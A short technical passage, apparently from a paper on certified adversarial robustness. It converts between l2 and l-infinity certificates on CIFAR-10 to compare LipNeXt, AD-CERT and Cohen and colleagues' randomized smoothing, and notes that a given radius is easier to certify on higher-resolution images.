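Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates is valid only if one ball lies inside the other. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√3,072. LipNeXt's 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. This is 9 points below AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is higher, at 92.7% compared with AD-CERT's 79.2%. LipNeXt had about 30 times as many weights as CNN7 and trained on synthetic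 images, so the difference does not show that Lipschitz bounds are better than interval bounds.

The same conversion is much less favourable at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because the corners of that ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from its centre. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers certified at most 14% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so they can certify no more than 14% at 1.74. AD-CERT certifies 35.8% for the ℓ∞ ball. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers only an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, which is less than a quarter of the smallest radius in the LipNeXt table.

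The same ℓ2 radius is also less demanding on larger images. If an image has twice the resolution in each direction, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed classifier can therefore use twice the σ and certify twice the radius with the same predictions. A radius of 1 is a weaker requirement per pixel on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.
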